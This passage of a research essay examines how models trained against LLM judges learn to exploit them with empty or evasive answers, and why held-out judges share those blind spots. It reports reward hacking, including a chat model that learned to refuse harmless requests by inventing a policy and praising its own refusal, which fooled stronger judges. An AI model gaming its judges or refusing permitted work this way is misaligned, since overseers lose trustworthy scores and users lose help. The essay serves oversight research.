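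Zhao and colleagues largely removed the defect by adding 20,000 fragments to a judge's training data. Each fragment was the first sentence of a model-written solution, labelled as wrong. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten empty answers 0.1% of the time on average. Its agreement with people on ordinary answers was 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.91 for a judge with the same base model but without the extra data.

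This suggests another way to tell a cue from a defect. A judge should lose some accuracy on ordinary cases when it learns to ignore a predictive cue, as robust image networks often do, but almost none when it unlearns a defect. The comparison here supports this only weakly, because the judge without the extra data already accepted just 1.1% of the empty answers.

Newer work shows that such defects are common but not universal. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven judges on 14 kinds of empty or evasive answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge released in 2026, accepted essentially only one kind, and a small judge built for checking answers accepted no kind on more than 0.4% of problems. A held-out judge that lacks a defect can therefore expose it, but researchers can't choose a judge for lacking a defect they don't yet know about.

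### Accuracy and approval

A colon works on these judges because their only task is to approve or reject. It couldn't raise a reader's accuracy on a varied set of questions. Let the true answer be $y = +1$ or $-1$, and let $r(a)$ be the verdict that the reader gives after seeing artifact $a$. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mathbb{E}[y \cdot r(a)]\right), \qquad \text{approval} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mathbb{E}[r(a)]\right),$$

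where $r(a) = +1$ counts as approval. The average in the first formula has the same form as Ilyas and colleagues' test for a useful feature. An accuracy reward therefore favours artifacts whose effect on the reader follows the truth, at least on the training questions. The truth doesn't appear in the second formula at all. If half the right verdicts are positive, a string that always produces a positive verdict gets 100% approval but only 50% accuracy.

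This makes the 8 points somewhat more likely to come from predictive cues if the writer's reward depended on the accuracy of the model's predictions about pupils. But that reward guarantees only a statistical link with the truth, which meaningless strings would also have if they marked weak and strong pupils. On an unbalanced set of questions, even a string that always produces the more common verdict would score well.

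An accuracy reward can also become an approval reward unintentionally. Asawa and colleagues checked tax returns against the correct amount, but on another task they had GPT-5 mini judge whether a review suited a given reading level. The advisor could have earned its reward on that task by exploiting the judge instead of helping the frozen model. Its advice did transfer to GPT-5, but GPT-5 mini was still the judge, so the transfer doesn't rule out exploitation.

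With an approval reward, the writer first has to stumble on something the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu and colleagues measured how often their writer, a small Qwen model, produced each kind of evasive answer before training, and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two to get what they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \mathrm{FPR}.$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 in their runs), $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers of that kind, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts such an answer. If the judge accepts one string 90% of the time but the writer produces it only once in 10,000 answers, that string receives about 0.02 rewards per step. A string that the judge accepts 60% of the time and the writer produces 3% of the time receives about 4.6, so training should reinforce that one first.

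Training led to exploitation in 12 of the main runs. The answer with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12, while the answer that the judge accepted most readily was exploited first in only 6. The writer hardly ever produced such answers by itself (19 times in 174,760), so the researchers had to add them to its earlier training data. Without this addition, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. A list of strings that fool a judge is therefore a poor guide to what a given writer will learn, which depends a lot on what the writer already tends to write.

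Exploitation also appeared only on hard problems. The researchers ran 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in difficulty. In 7 of them the writer exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight, each accepted answer gets a bonus of

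$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

An answer gets 2.47 if it is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, but only 0.54 if the judge accepts six. On a hard problem, the only accepted answer may be an empty one. The judge's approval is therefore most likely to be wrong where the writer can't do the task, which is also where people most want help checking its work.

### Why held-out models are not independent

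Researchers would usually look for exploitation by trying a different judge, and sometimes this works. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained chat models against small Qwen judges, then had a much larger held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, score the results. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the chat models eventually earned top marks from them but falling marks from gpt-oss-120b, which showed that the chat models were exploiting the small judges.

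When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the chat models also scored very well with gpt-oss-120b. One, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse harmless requests, such as one for an essay about habits that lead to success. It invented a policy that forbade the request and added a note praising its own refusal. This also fooled GPT-4.1, which chose the model's output over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of a public benchmark, even though it compared answers in pairs and used a different prompt. Two stronger held-out judges had therefore favored text that a person could dismiss at a glance, and the researchers discovered the problem by reading the text.

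The exploits fooled gpt-oss-120b partly because the small judges had been trained on its scores and written reasoning. This training data connected the Qwen judges to an OpenAI model. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, exploits found against them no longer fooled gpt-oss-120b. The 4-billion-parameter version still agreed with it almost as well on ordinary answers (85.1, against 85.9 with the reasoning). It is less clear why GPT-4.1 was also fooled. It comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, and chat models built on two other base models didn't reach the same level on the benchmark.

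Models also share mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement on that second leaderboard was only about 7 or 8 points higher for models with the same developer or the same base architecture, so these similarities can't explain most of the excess over chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when their developers and architectures differed.

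These figures probably overstate how far the models share defects. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would be drawn to many of the same ones. If the answer key is wrong on a few questions, accurate models will agree on the right answer and the study will count their agreement as a shared error.

Shared errors still distort the scores a judge model gives. Suppose the judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, the model it is grading answers 60 correctly, and both get 55 of the same questions right. Both are then wrong on 15. If their wrong answers coincide 60% of the time, the judge marks 9 errors as correct. It also rejects 5 right answers because its own answers to those questions are wrong, so it reports a score of 64 instead of 60. If their wrong answers coincided at the chance rate of one in three, the judge would accept only 5 errors and the score would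 be 60. Kim and colleagues found that judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same developer or family.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is how often two models agree, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option, and $c_{exp}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42.

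Researchers had nine judge models grade written answers without a reference answer. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for the graded model's accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, and they warn that using a held-out judge isn't enough.

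Neither study tested texts optimised against a reader, so we can only infer that models with similar errors will also respond to the same triggers. Image networks with similar errors on ordinary photographs can still differ in what fools them. The inference is still reasonable enough to affect the choice of held-out readers. Two models from different companies that make the same mistakes should count for less than two whose mistakes differ.

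### Tests that could separate a cue from a defect

The most informative held-out readers would be able to do the task and would differ in their training data and in which other models' outputs they learned from. If the 14-point gain for an unrelated model appeared across several such readers, it would be unlikely to come from a quirk of one model lineage, but it could still come from a defect found in almost any language model.

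Researchers can also test the gain by paraphrasing the summaries, which takes little work. A person or an unrelated model rewrites them without changing their meaning, and the researchers measure the gain again. If most of it remains, the readers were probably using the meaning. Summaries from the untrained model should be rewritten in the same way for comparison, because a capable rewriter may make any text clearer. A fall in the gain is harder to interpret, because a reader might respond to a true statement only when it contains a particular word.

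In Asawa and colleagues' experiments, some of the advice would still work if paraphrased. In one task the frozen model wrote reviews for named people, each with a preferred length that the prompt didn't mention. One of them, Matei, wanted ten words. Before training, the advisor suggested 500 to 600 words for him, and afterwards about 8 to 10. The trained advisor's advice raised the score of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had not been used in training, from 0.43 to 0.84 out of 1. A person could follow the same instruction, so this gain belongs with the points shared with people.

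Training a new model on the artifacts and testing it on ordinary cases gives a different kind of evidence. Cetin and colleagues did something close to this when they tested their teacher's students on problems without explanations. Before training the teacher, they also had it write 16 explanations for each problem, ranked these by reward and trained a separate student on each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations did better, with a correlation of 0.89 between rank and performance. The higher-reward explanations evidently contained something that helped students on new problems.

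The teacher's explanations also helped a student with 32 billion parameters, although the reward had come from a 7-billion-parameter model. With 1,000 examples, this student averaged 71.4 on the three benchmarks, against 65.6 for one trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. But the teacher and all these students were Qwen models. Experiments on subliminal learning show that related models can pick up signals that most others can't use, so a test with a student from another model family would be stricter.

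A fresh learner could improve by using only the readable statements in the pupil summaries, so its improvement would not show that the summaries also contain hidden cues. Image researchers avoided this problem by giving altered photographs labels that contradicted what the pictures showed. A writer rewarded for wrong answers could produce the same kind of data in text.

Researchers would train this second writer against the same reader and reward it whenever the reader made a prediction chosen at random beforehand, right or wrong. The writer could easily succeed by lying, so people would have to check that each summary still described the pupil correctly. They would also have to rule out misleading emphasis, for instance by letting the writer change only the wording of a fixed list of facts. If the writer could still get the reader to make whichever prediction was chosen, the reader would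 be responding to something other than the summary's plain meaning.

The researchers would then label each summary with the chosen prediction, train a fresh learner on the labelled summaries and test it on notes written by teachers. If the learner did better than chance, the hidden cues would also occur in ordinary notes and help to predict pupils' answers. Otherwise, the cues would look more like a defect, or a code found only in this writer's summaries. As with Nakkiran's images, a null result would be convincing only if the same learner could pick up known cues from a similar amount of data.

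The table lists what each source of a gain should lead to, predicted by analogy with the image experiments. Researchers have run several of these tests separately, but the full combination on one writer is still a proposal.

| Source of the gain | People | Unrelated models | After paraphrase | Fresh learner on ordinary cases | Writer rewarded for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable information | Gain | Gain | Mostly remains | Improves | Has to lie or mislead openly |
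| Predictive cue that people miss | Little or no gain | Often gain | Mostly lost | Improves | Can mislead many models with accurate text |
| Defect that models share | Little or no gain | Gain | Mostly lost | No improvement | Can mislead many models with accurate text |
| Quirk of one reader | No gain | No gain | Mostly lost | No improvement | Can mislead only that reader with accurate text |

A predictive cue and a shared defect lead to nearly the same results in every test except the one with the fresh learner. A transfer rate alone therefore can't show which produced the 8 points, however many held-out models the researchers add. The fresh learner might improve by an intermediate amount, such as 3 of the 8 points. That would suggest a mixture, though the split it implied between cue and defect would depend on how well that learner could use the cue.
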